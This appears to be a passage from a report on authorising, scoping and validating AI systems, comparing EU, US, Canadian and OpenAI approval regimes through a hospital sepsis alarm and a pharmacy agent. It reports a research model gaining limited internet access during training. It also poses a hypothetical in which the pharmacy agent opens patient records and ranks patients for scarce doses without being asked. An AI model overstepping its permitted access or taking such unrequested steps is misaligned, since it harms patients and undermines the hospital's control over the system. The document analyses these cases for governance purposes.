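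Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. The vendor of the sepsis alarm will therefore use its usual notified body, which will check the AI requirements as part of the device assessment and must also review the vendor's quality management for AI. According to the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's page, these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. If a sector's law doesn't require a manufacturer to use a notified body, including AI in the product does not by itself create that requirement.

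The amendments also give the AI Office a part in approval by making it responsible for outside assessments of certain systems it supervises. These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The Office will delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which the provider will pay directly.

All of this concerns what the vendor may sell. The Act does not require anyone at the hospital to sign a decision to start.

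### The American official who signs for the risk

In US federal agencies, an *authorising official* decides whether a system may operate. Under SP 800-37, the *system owner*, who is in charge of building and running the system, documents its safeguards. A *control assessor* tests whether the safeguards work and writes a report. The owner then lists the remaining weaknesses, with dates for fixing them. The authorising official reads all of this and either signs an "authorisation to operate", often with conditions, or refuses. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official has to sign it personally and can't be a contractor.

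NIST expects the authorising official to be senior enough to control a budget or to be in charge of the work that the system supports. This person has a stake in the outcome, since the head of a service suffers both when a useful system comes late and when a bad one fails. Someone with no stake could refuse every system without consequence to themselves. NIST seeks independence in the assessor rather than the authorising official, and lets the official decide how much independence a given system needs.

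SP 800-37 covers security and privacy, so an authorisation to operate is weak evidence that an AI system works as intended. For example, an alarm with perfect access controls can still miss 73 patients a year.

### Canada raises the approval with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more senior approval for systems that could do more harm. It covers systems that federal departments use to make or help make administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score places the system in one of four levels. Levels I and II need no special approval. At level III, where effects on people are large and hard to reverse, the department's top civil servant must approve the system. At level IV, approval must come from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet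 ministers.

This saves senior people's time for the systems that need it, but the department itself answers the questions that determine how senior the approver must be. Level III begins above 50% of the maximum impact score, and a department that does well enough on the questions about safeguards has its score reduced by 15%. A benefits tool that scored 55% would drop to about 47%, which is level II, and nobody outside the programme would have to approve it. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, and departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

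### Minimum practices and ways around the deadline

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which is the full title of OMB's M-25-21, adds a separate decision for "high-impact" AI on top of the authorisation to operate. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange human oversight. They must also offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public.

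A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development checks the impact assessment for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments before signing. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it.

An agency's chief AI officer can excuse AI from the safeguards in two ways. The officer may certify a small, short pilot, which people should be able to opt out of where possible. The officer may also waive a particular practice after a written risk assessment finds that compliance would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate waivers, must recertify them every year, may revoke them at any time, and must report each one to OMB within 30 days. Under the memorandum, the officer is also asked to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the person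 who can excuse AI from the safeguards has a strong reason to want it in use.

An agency does not have to follow the practices if it decides that a use is not high-impact. The memorandum presumes that some categories of use are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The wording leaves plenty of room to disagree. If a US veterans' hospital used the sepsis alarm, its managers could argue that the nurse's examination was the principal basis for treatment and that the alert only prompted the nurse to look. The memorandum says that human oversight does not rule out a high-impact finding, but it doesn't say how much the treatment decision must depend on the alert for the use to count as high-impact.

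### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The federal inventory for 2025 listed about 3,600 AI uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That total includes pilots, uses in development and retired uses. GovExec (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

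Agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they weren't. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

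FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the deadline or shortly afterwards. The VA said it had complied. It filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools for reviewing colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and monitoring as still in development.

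Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at one laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. The new label may well be right for office software, but an agency facing a deadline has an obvious reason to choose it. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

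Waivers were rare. FedScoop mentions one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The inventory lists that tool as not high-impact. If that listing is correct, the tool didn't need a waiver.

Under the previous rules, agencies that couldn't comply in time usually relied on extensions. In December 2024, 206 of the 227 uses then classed as affecting rights or safety received up to an extra year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing new risks and for impact assessments. M-25-21's rules on high-impact AI don't provide for extensions, so a late agency has to stop the system, obtain a waiver or, in what probably looks like the easiest option, conclude that the system was never high-impact.

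### What the inspectors found

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside US agencies, have found larger gaps than the agencies' own statements suggest. At the Department of Agriculture (USDA), 73 of 82 operational AI uses started without authorisation to operate, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact, and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews and had missed the April deadline. USDA OIG blamed a process that prioritised adopting AI over security and governance, and the department agreed to all four recommendations.

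The 82 uses came from the department's 2024 inventory, which relied on staff to report their own tools. The inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete. A missing authorisation means that no senior official had formally accepted the risk of running the tool, though it doesn't prove that the tool is unsafe.

The VA case is closer to that of the sepsis alarm. VA doctors and nurses use two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. In *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA OIG reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and found that 79 were clinical. The department had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a purpose-built note-taking tool, as high-impact and tested it before use. It had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, though most of the clinical prompts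 used them for similar work.

VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text rather than finding existing pages. The leaders had also interpreted the White House's instructions as a reason to be less strict. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The department agreed to consider similar safeguards for the chatbots, with a target date of April 2027.

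Other reviews found similar problems:

- The Internal Revenue Service has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, as Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) added that the agency kept inconsistent records of data-quality checks on high-impact models.
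- The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later called for a governance board and better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had published no inventory at all until March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

More uses of AI may soon fall outside the high-impact category. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is likely not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). The EU, by contrast, generally classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk.

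### How OpenAI decides on a release

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, authorise their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. It keeps models in closed test environments during research, tests and monitors their behaviour before and during staff use, and adds protections against misuse at release.

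Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. This person resembles NIST's authorising official, except that the company also wrote the criteria.

The criteria can still have consequences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of the "Critical" rating, the company's rules required stronger safeguards before release.

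A board committee at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, can also halt model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants the company's nonprofit parent to keep control. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had requested more information on many other occasions. The two requests for delay show that the committee is willing to use its power, but they don't establish whether it should have used it more often.

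A release review comes too late to prevent harm during research. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it handles legal duties on severe risks, covers its externally deployed models, but covers internal use only "in some cases".

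### Should builder, checker and approver be different people?

All five regimes separate building, checking and approving to some extent, though self-assessment under the AI Act leaves all three inside one company. The usual argument for separation is that builders want to see their system in use and have got used to its faults, while a checker who gains nothing from the launch has less reason to overlook them. The approver can then weigh those faults against the benefits, which is a judgement about patients or citizens more than about software.

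Small organisations object, as small banks do, that they don't have enough staff, and even large agencies are short of people. In October 2026 a USDA technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official was talking about oversight of AI in use, but reviews before launch also need skilled staff. A shortage of staff justifies concentrating on systems that can do serious harm, as Canada does, or sharing a checker with a neighbouring hospital, but it doesn't justify letting the builder of a sepsis alarm approve it alone.

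A harder problem is that checkers and approvers depend on the builder's evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor's tests miss 10 of every 100 serious faults. A checker who runs fresh tests and finds 80% of what is left lets 2 through. A checker who only rereads the vendor's results will let through nearly all 10, however honest and independent that person is. The approver then sees two signatures and feels safer than the evidence warrants. (The next sections take up what independent validation involves.)

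This problem is extreme for frontier developers, because few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement gives the assessors a chance to produce their own evidence, though OpenAI still controls their access.

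The builder, the checker and the approver can also all be under pressure to launch. Providers pay notified bodies and can often choose among them. A chief executive who approves a model also answers to investors. The pressure need not be commercial, since nobody at the VA stood to profit from the chatbots. Separating the roles helps against one person's bias, but it helps much less when everyone has the same reason to approve. It then matters more whether an outsider can see the decision and reverse it. The inspectors general could see what USDA and the VA had done but could not reverse it.

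### Approving an AI agent does not approve its purchases

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through other software, for example by sending messages, changing code or paying bills. If the hospital authorises an agent to keep its pharmacy stocked, that decision doesn't settle whether the agent may spend €50,000 on one order.

To let an AI agent place orders, a hospital needs delegated authority, meaning that a person lends the agent a limited part of their own power to act. For example, a chief pharmacist who may place orders of up to €5,000 could let the agent order from approved suppliers, up to €1,000 at a time, for the next month. The agent has its own identity in the hospital's systems, separate from the pharmacist's login. When it places an order, the purchasing software checks which agent placed it, on whose behalf, and whether the order is within the limits. If it is not,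 the software holds the order until a person approves it.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends much the same approach. It advises organisations to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, to link each agent's identity to a person or department accountable for it, and to require human approval at significant points, such as payments or irreversible actions. It also warns that people may start approving requests out of habit, so organisations should check that the approvals still work.

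The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed testing how well existing standards for logins and access rights work for agents and invited comments on the gaps. One of its questions was how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. An administrator can list the few actions an ordinary program performs every day, but an agent chooses its own steps. Narrow permissions force the agent to keep stopping to ask, while broad ones mean the organisation has approved actions that nobody considered.

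If the agent places 120 orders a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one, approving them all takes four hours. If only the 6 orders above €1,000 need approval, it takes 12 minutes, but the other 114 orders could total up to €114,000 a day without anyone looking at them. The hospital therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each order. It should write both limits into the decision that authorises the agent, so that a busy pharmacist can't raise them alone.

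## Intended use: what the system is approved to do

Regulators work from a system's intended use, meaning the purpose, users, setting and conditions for which a company offers it or an authority approves it. Nobody can test a claim that the sepsis alarm has 80% sensitivity without knowing which patients the claim covers and what staff will do with the alerts. The pharmacy agent also needs a stated intended use, because its spending limits restrict how much it can order but don't specify what it is for.

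### Definitions in three fields

The AI Act calls a system's intended use its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider has in mind for the system, together with the "specific context and conditions" of that use. The provider specifies it in the instructions for use, in sales material and statements, and in the technical documentation. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider that hasn't stated a purpose can't say how well its system performs in the Act's sense.

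People will also use the alarm in ways the vendor didn't intend. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". For example, a nurse might treat the alarm's silence as proof that a patient doesn't have sepsis, which anyone who has worked on a busy ward could predict. The provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of such misuse and warn deployers about them, but need not plan for misuse that isn't reasonably foreseeable.

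White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) says this definition doesn't settle whether the intention that counts is the provider's, the deployer's or someone else's. The definition of intended purpose names the provider, which answers most of that objection, but it doesn't settle how likely a misuse must be to count as foreseeable.

In US device law, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the device's labelling, according to *Meaning of intended uses* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). "Objective" means the FDA looks at what the maker said and did. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the circumstances of sale and, since 2021, the product's "design or composition". Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) also lists internal documents, directions to the sales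 force and claims that never reached the public. If the sepsis alarm had a hidden setting for children, the FDA could treat that as evidence that it was intended for use in children, whatever the label said.

Self-driving vehicles have a narrower version of intended use, called the operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the regulation that requires manufacturers to specify the system's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits,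 weather and lighting, and the other road users it will meet. For example, a driverless taxi might be limited to certain city streets, speeds below 50 km/h and weather without snow.

An operational design domain specifies the setting in detail but not the task, which is always driving. US device law defines the task through the intended use, and the FDA separately asks makers for "indications for use", which name the disease and the patients. The AI Act's definition covers the task and its context but does not list what the context includes. Article 13 partly fills this gap for high-risk systems by requiring instructions that cover, where appropriate, the input data and how well the system works for particular groups of people.

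### A bad statement and a better one

Suppose the vendor of the sepsis alarm states its intended use as "The system supports clinicians in the early recognition of deteriorating patients." This statement is almost impossible to test. "Deteriorating" could refer to sepsis or heart failure, "early" has no number attached, and the patients could be newborns. The vendor could maintain that the statement was true whatever the test found.

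A more useful statement would give a tester something to check on each point:

| Element | Statement | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicts sepsis within the next six hours | How many cases had an alert in the six hours before diagnosis, leaving out alerts after antibiotics had started |
| Users | Ward nurses who have completed the vendor's training | Whether the nurses who answer alerts have done the training and understand the score |
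| People affected | Inpatients aged 18 or over | Results by age and sex, and whether the software rejects a 15-year-old's record |
| Setting | General wards, excluding intensive care and maternity | Whether the test records come from comparable wards |
| Inputs | Vital signs at least every four hours; laboratory results at most one hour old | Timestamps, and what the screen shows when a result is late |
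| Exclusions | Ruling out sepsis; starting antibiotics without an examination; allocating beds | Whether the screen reads "no alert" or, misleadingly, "no sepsis" |

Because this statement sets a one-hour limit on laboratory results, the vendor and the hospital would have much less to argue about after the death in which results arrived three hours late.

Precise conditions can also make a product look better than it is. If the laboratory delivers results within the hour for only 60% of patients, the vendor's evidence covers 12 of the hospital's 20 daily admissions. The vendor can truthfully call its product validated, even though nobody has shown that the alarm works for the other 8. Before buying, the hospital should count how many of its patients meet the conditions.

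### What a brochure can reveal

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, explain how to work out whether a system's intended purpose makes it high-risk. The EU AI Act had required them by 2 February, as datalawgy noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

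A system is high-risk if it has even one high-risk purpose, whether or not that is its main one. The European Commission gives the example of a bank's internal model for calculating how much capital the bank must hold, which is not a high-risk use. If the bank also uses the same system to score loan applicants, the whole system is high-risk.

The draft is strictest about products that companies market for almost any use. Suppose a chatbot developer's terms of service forbid use in recruitment, but its website features a case study of a personnel department that used the chatbot to fill ten posts. According to the European Commission, the ban does not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category, because the developer's own examples promote the forbidden use. The same applies if a developer presents its product as suitable for all sorts of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses,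 particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. To keep its product out of the category, the developer must describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may set a demanding standard. Many developers advertise their products for personnel work, legal research and public-sector decisions. It seems reasonable that a company shouldn't profit from advertising a use that it disowns in its terms. The draft's position is harder to defend when a developer never mentions hiring, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a court might not accept that a provider specifies a use by failing to mention it.

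The draft would also weaken the one-sentence opt-out that lets a chatbot developer avoid helping customers who repurpose its system. If the developer's marketing contradicts that sentence, the chatbot would be treated as high-risk from the start, and the developer as its provider.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. This differs from the US federal rules, under which several agencies argued that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The Act exempts systems on its list of sensitive uses if they only do narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating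 or predicting things about them from their personal data.

### Splitting a system into harmless parts

The European Commission treats components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a vendor that divides its product to avoid the high-risk category might not succeed. Suppose a vendor sells three hiring modules: one that turns CVs into a searchable database, one that compares each CV with the job description, and one that scores the comparison. The database module alone would probably be exempt as a procedural task, but it loses that exemption when the three are treated as one system.

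A module that books interviews can stay outside the high-risk category if it is separable and provides no input to the selection of candidates. This rule is sensible, though it will produce disputes about where one system ends. The draft also draws some fine distinctions of its own. For example, it classifies software as high-risk if it analyzes an emergency call for signs of a life-threatening emergency, but not if it only transcribes the call and picks out keywords.

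### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

A recruiter pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. Under the draft, ranking applicants is a high-risk use even if the recruiter can ignore the ranking, because it is enough that the output "appreciably influences" the decision. An applicant who asks the same chatbot how to improve a CV for the same job is not using it for a high-risk purpose, because the applicant controls that use and the employer never sees the advice.

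The developer has the provider's duties if its materials promote the chatbot for hiring. If the materials consistently exclude hiring, an employer that uses the chatbot for hiring may become the provider by changing its purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted in the article, calls the provisions potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it.

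It is unclear how far one employee's experiment commits the whole company. An employer would have a decent argument that it never changed the system's purpose if it had told staff not to rank applicants and blocked the obvious ways of doing so, but not if it knew about the practice and benefited from the time saved.

### A warning tool that starts to ration beds

A system's use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In January, nurses at the hospital use the alarm to choose whom to examine. In March, the manager who allocates beds asks for a copy of the alert list. By June, when intensive care is nearly full, the manager sorts the list by risk score and allocates beds in that order, starting with the highest score.

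The vendor's evidence doesn't support this use. Over ten days, 27 patients trigger alerts, and 8 of them have sepsis. If intensive care has 10 beds for these 27 patients, all 8 patients with sepsis get beds if their scores are the highest, but none do if the 19 false alerts all score higher. Both outcomes are consistent with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because those figures depend only on whether each score crosses the alert threshold, not on the order of the scores above it. Even a perfect ranking by sepsis risk wouldn't account for patients who need intensive care for other reasons.

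The draft guidelines don't make clear how to classify the new use. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is in the high-risk category for emergency services, while software that estimates healing times for bed management is not. Ranking ward patients for intensive care falls somewhere between the two. The alarm is already high-risk as a medical device, so this classification matters less than the missing evidence.

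The vendor's obligations depend on how it designed and sold the system. If it built a button that sorts patients by score, rationing is a misuse it should have foreseen. If its sales staff demonstrated the button as a way to run bed meetings, rationing is arguably part of the intended purpose, and the vendor needs evidence that the ranking works.

### A doctor who goes outside the label

Suppose a doctor uses the adult alarm for a 15-year-old. US law generally leaves doctors free to use an approved device "off-label", meaning for a purpose or patient its label doesn't cover. The rules focus more on the vendor's conduct. Under the eCFR text, the FDA would not conclude that a vendor intends a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using the device that way. It could reach that conclusion if the vendor handed out score thresholds for teenagers.

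The FDA took six years to settle whether a maker's knowledge of off-label use could count against the maker. In 2015 it proposed deleting an older provision that allowed this, but it kept the provision in its 2017 rule and arguably strengthened it, as FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts. After an outcry, the agency returned to something close to the original proposal and finalised it in 2021.

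The current rule does not make a vendor responsible for an off-label use just because the vendor knows about it. If it did, the vendor's safest course would be not to look at how hospitals use the product. But the rule also lets a vendor stay quiet while it watches off-label use grow. This is an argument for counting knowledge, since a vendor that earns half its revenue from an untested use has little reason to test it.

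The EU's AI Act places more responsibility on the hospital. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a hospital using one must take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use. The same decision about the 15-year-old could therefore put an EU hospital in breach even if the doctor's judgement was good. A careful hospital would need a procedure for exceptions, with a named doctor to approve them and a record of the reasons.

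### An agent that chooses its own subtasks

The pharmacy agent's job is to keep medicines in stock. Suppose a supplier runs out of an antibiotic. To make the remaining doses last, the agent opens the emergency department's records, ranks the waiting patients by urgency and reserves doses for those at the top. None of these steps costs money, so the spending limits don't stop them.

The draft treats an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Whether that covers a patient ranking nobody asked for depends largely on how the provider described the agent. If the provider sells it for any task in a hospital, the rule on broad marketing would probably bring emergency triage within its intended purpose, but the ranking falls outside that purpose if the provider sells it only for ordering stock.

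The ranking may not count as a foreseeable misuse, because the Act's definition refers to human behaviour and interaction with other systems, and here the agent chose the step itself. But a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading, since the agent could rank patients only by interacting with the system that holds their records.

"Keep the pharmacy stocked" is therefore a poor intended-use statement for an agent, although it would do for a human assistant. The hospital should also list the data the agent may read, the tools it may use and the effects it may have. For instance, the list might allow the agent to read stock levels and order from approved suppliers, but forbid it to open patient records or reserve doses for particular people. A tester can tell the agent to try each forbidden action and check whether the software blocks it.

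### Can anyone assure a system with no particular use?

These cases suggest a more general argument. Assurance needs a stated use. General-purpose systems have no bounded use. So nobody can assure them.

The AI Act's definitions give the argument some support. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, and a general-purpose AI system as one with the "capability to serve a variety of purposes". A chatbot's performance on legal summaries is weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic, and even a tester who checks a hundred tasks will not have checked every task a customer might try.

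Assurance requires a claim specific enough to be proved false, but that claim can be about a harm rather than an intended use. For example, a tester can check whether a model gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing what most customers use it for. The EU Code of Practice takes this approach to large-scale risks from the most capable models.

Assurance against named harms can miss harms that nobody listed, and it doesn't show whether the system does a particular job well. For example, a hospital can't use the nerve-agent test to predict whether the chatbot will leave a penicillin allergy out of a discharge letter.

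A general-purpose chatbot has no bounded use as the developer sells it, but the system a hospital installs can have one. The hospital could replace the open text box with a form that takes one patient's record and returns a draft discharge letter. Doctors then couldn't easily use the system for anything else, even though the underlying model would still be capable of other tasks.

Such limits work best when software can detect that it has left its permitted conditions. A car can check its location and speed, but a chatbot with an open text box can't detect how its answers will be used. A recruiter who asks it to "summarise these CVs" may be ranking applicants or just saving time. The hospital can make the limits firmer by narrowing the interface, but it then loses much of the flexibility it wanted from a general chatbot.

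Alternatively, the hospital can keep the open chatbot and test each use separately, but this is laborious. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 79 clinical prompts among those that staff had shared. If testing one prompt properly took 20 hours, testing them all would take 1,580 hours, or most of a working year for one person, and by then staff would have written more. The hospital could save time by testing similar prompts as a group, such as those that summarise notes, but it would be less certain about each one.

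The argument therefore succeeds against the claim that a chatbot is fit for whatever staff may ask of it, but not against a discharge-letter tool or a claim about nerve agents. A hospital that gives every nurse an open chatbot and no list of approved uses has no assurance for most of what the nurses do with it, however good the developer's own safety tests were.

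## Validation: evidence that the system works for that use

With a precise statement of what the sepsis alarm is for, the hospital can ask for evidence that the alarm does that job. Validation produces this evidence by checking that a system meets the needs of its intended use in the setting where people will use it.

Verification is a narrower check of whether a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification requires an alert within 60 seconds of a patient's risk score crossing the threshold. A tester enters a high score, the alert appears after 20 seconds, and the software passes. The software could pass every such test and still be useless on the ward, for instance because the specified threshold is too high.

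A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. The vendor could run its model on a public database of intensive-care records and show that it beats three rivals. That would help a buyer choose between products, but this hospital wants an alarm for general wards.

Machine-learning developers use "validation" in yet another sense. They usually fit a model to a training set, compare versions of it on a "validation set", and keep a test set for the final evaluation. If a developer tries 20 versions and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set, that score will overstate how well the version performs, because it probably came partly from luck. The AI Act follows this usage, defining "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a trained system, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before sale. A vendor that says it "validated the model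 on 10,000 patients" may therefore mean only that it used their data to tune the model.

Validation in the sense of assurance also varies a lot in strength:

| Evidence | Which patients | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Patients held back from the data of the hospitals that supplied the training set | Quirks of those hospitals |
| External validation | Patients at hospitals that supplied no training data | Differences between those hospitals and this one |
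| Local validation on old records | This hospital's past patients | Late data, if the records show when staff took a blood sample but not when the result arrived |
| Silent trial | This hospital's current patients, with the alerts hidden from staff | How staff respond to alerts |
| Impact study | Current patients whose nurses see the alerts | Other changes during the study, unless chance decides who gets the alarm |

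### What the AI Act and the FDA ask for

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. A vendor that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. Article 10 requires the data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

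None of these articles sets a minimum level of performance. The vendor could decide that 60% sensitivity is appropriate for a sepsis alarm, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue why it isn't. Harmonised standards are supposed to leave less open to dispute once they are finished. The Act also doesn't require the hospital, as the deployer, to validate the alarm on its own patients.

The FDA's quality rules require device makers to validate that a product meets the requirements of its intended use. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance applies this to AI-enabled device software and warns that developers often use "validation" to mean tuning. It recommends testing on data independent of the training data, ideally from different clinical sites, and reporting results for relevant patient subgroups along with their uncertainty. Where a clinician works with the software, the maker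 may also need to test the two together. A US vendor that followed this advice would have good external validation, but its test sites still might not resemble the hospital that buys the product.

### How US bank regulators describe the work

Bank supervisors have written about validation for longer and in more detail. On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out SR 26-2 in full.

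The guidance divides validation into three components. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default.

A validator assesses conceptual soundness by examining the model's design and assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. If the developers used only data from years of low interest rates, the validator should ask for reasons to trust the model when rates are high. When a model's theory is hard to assess directly, the guidance suggests comparing the model with others or using techniques that help people interpret its predictions.

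Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. If the model predicted 400 defaults among 10,000 loans and 600 borrowers defaulted, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The third component, ongoing monitoring, continues these checks as products, customers and markets change. A later section covers it.

The hospital would benefit from both outcomes analysis and a review of conceptual soundness. Outcomes analysis would show that the alarm was missing cases of sepsis, but probably not why. Someone reviewing conceptual soundness would find the vendor's assumption that laboratory results arrive within an hour, and could ask the laboratory whether they do.

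Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance advises it to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

The amount of validation a model needs depends partly on its materiality, which combines its influence on business decisions with the importance of its purpose. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes. This saves effort, but the bank judges materiality itself, much as Canadian departments score their own systems.

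### Effective challenge, with less about independence

"Effective challenge" is the guidance's term for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to make others act. If a junior analyst correctly reports that a lending model is broken and the head of lending ignores the report, the analyst hasn't provided effective challenge.

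SR 11-7 listed the requirements as incentives, competence and influence. The new guidance drops detailed advice on separate reporting lines, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

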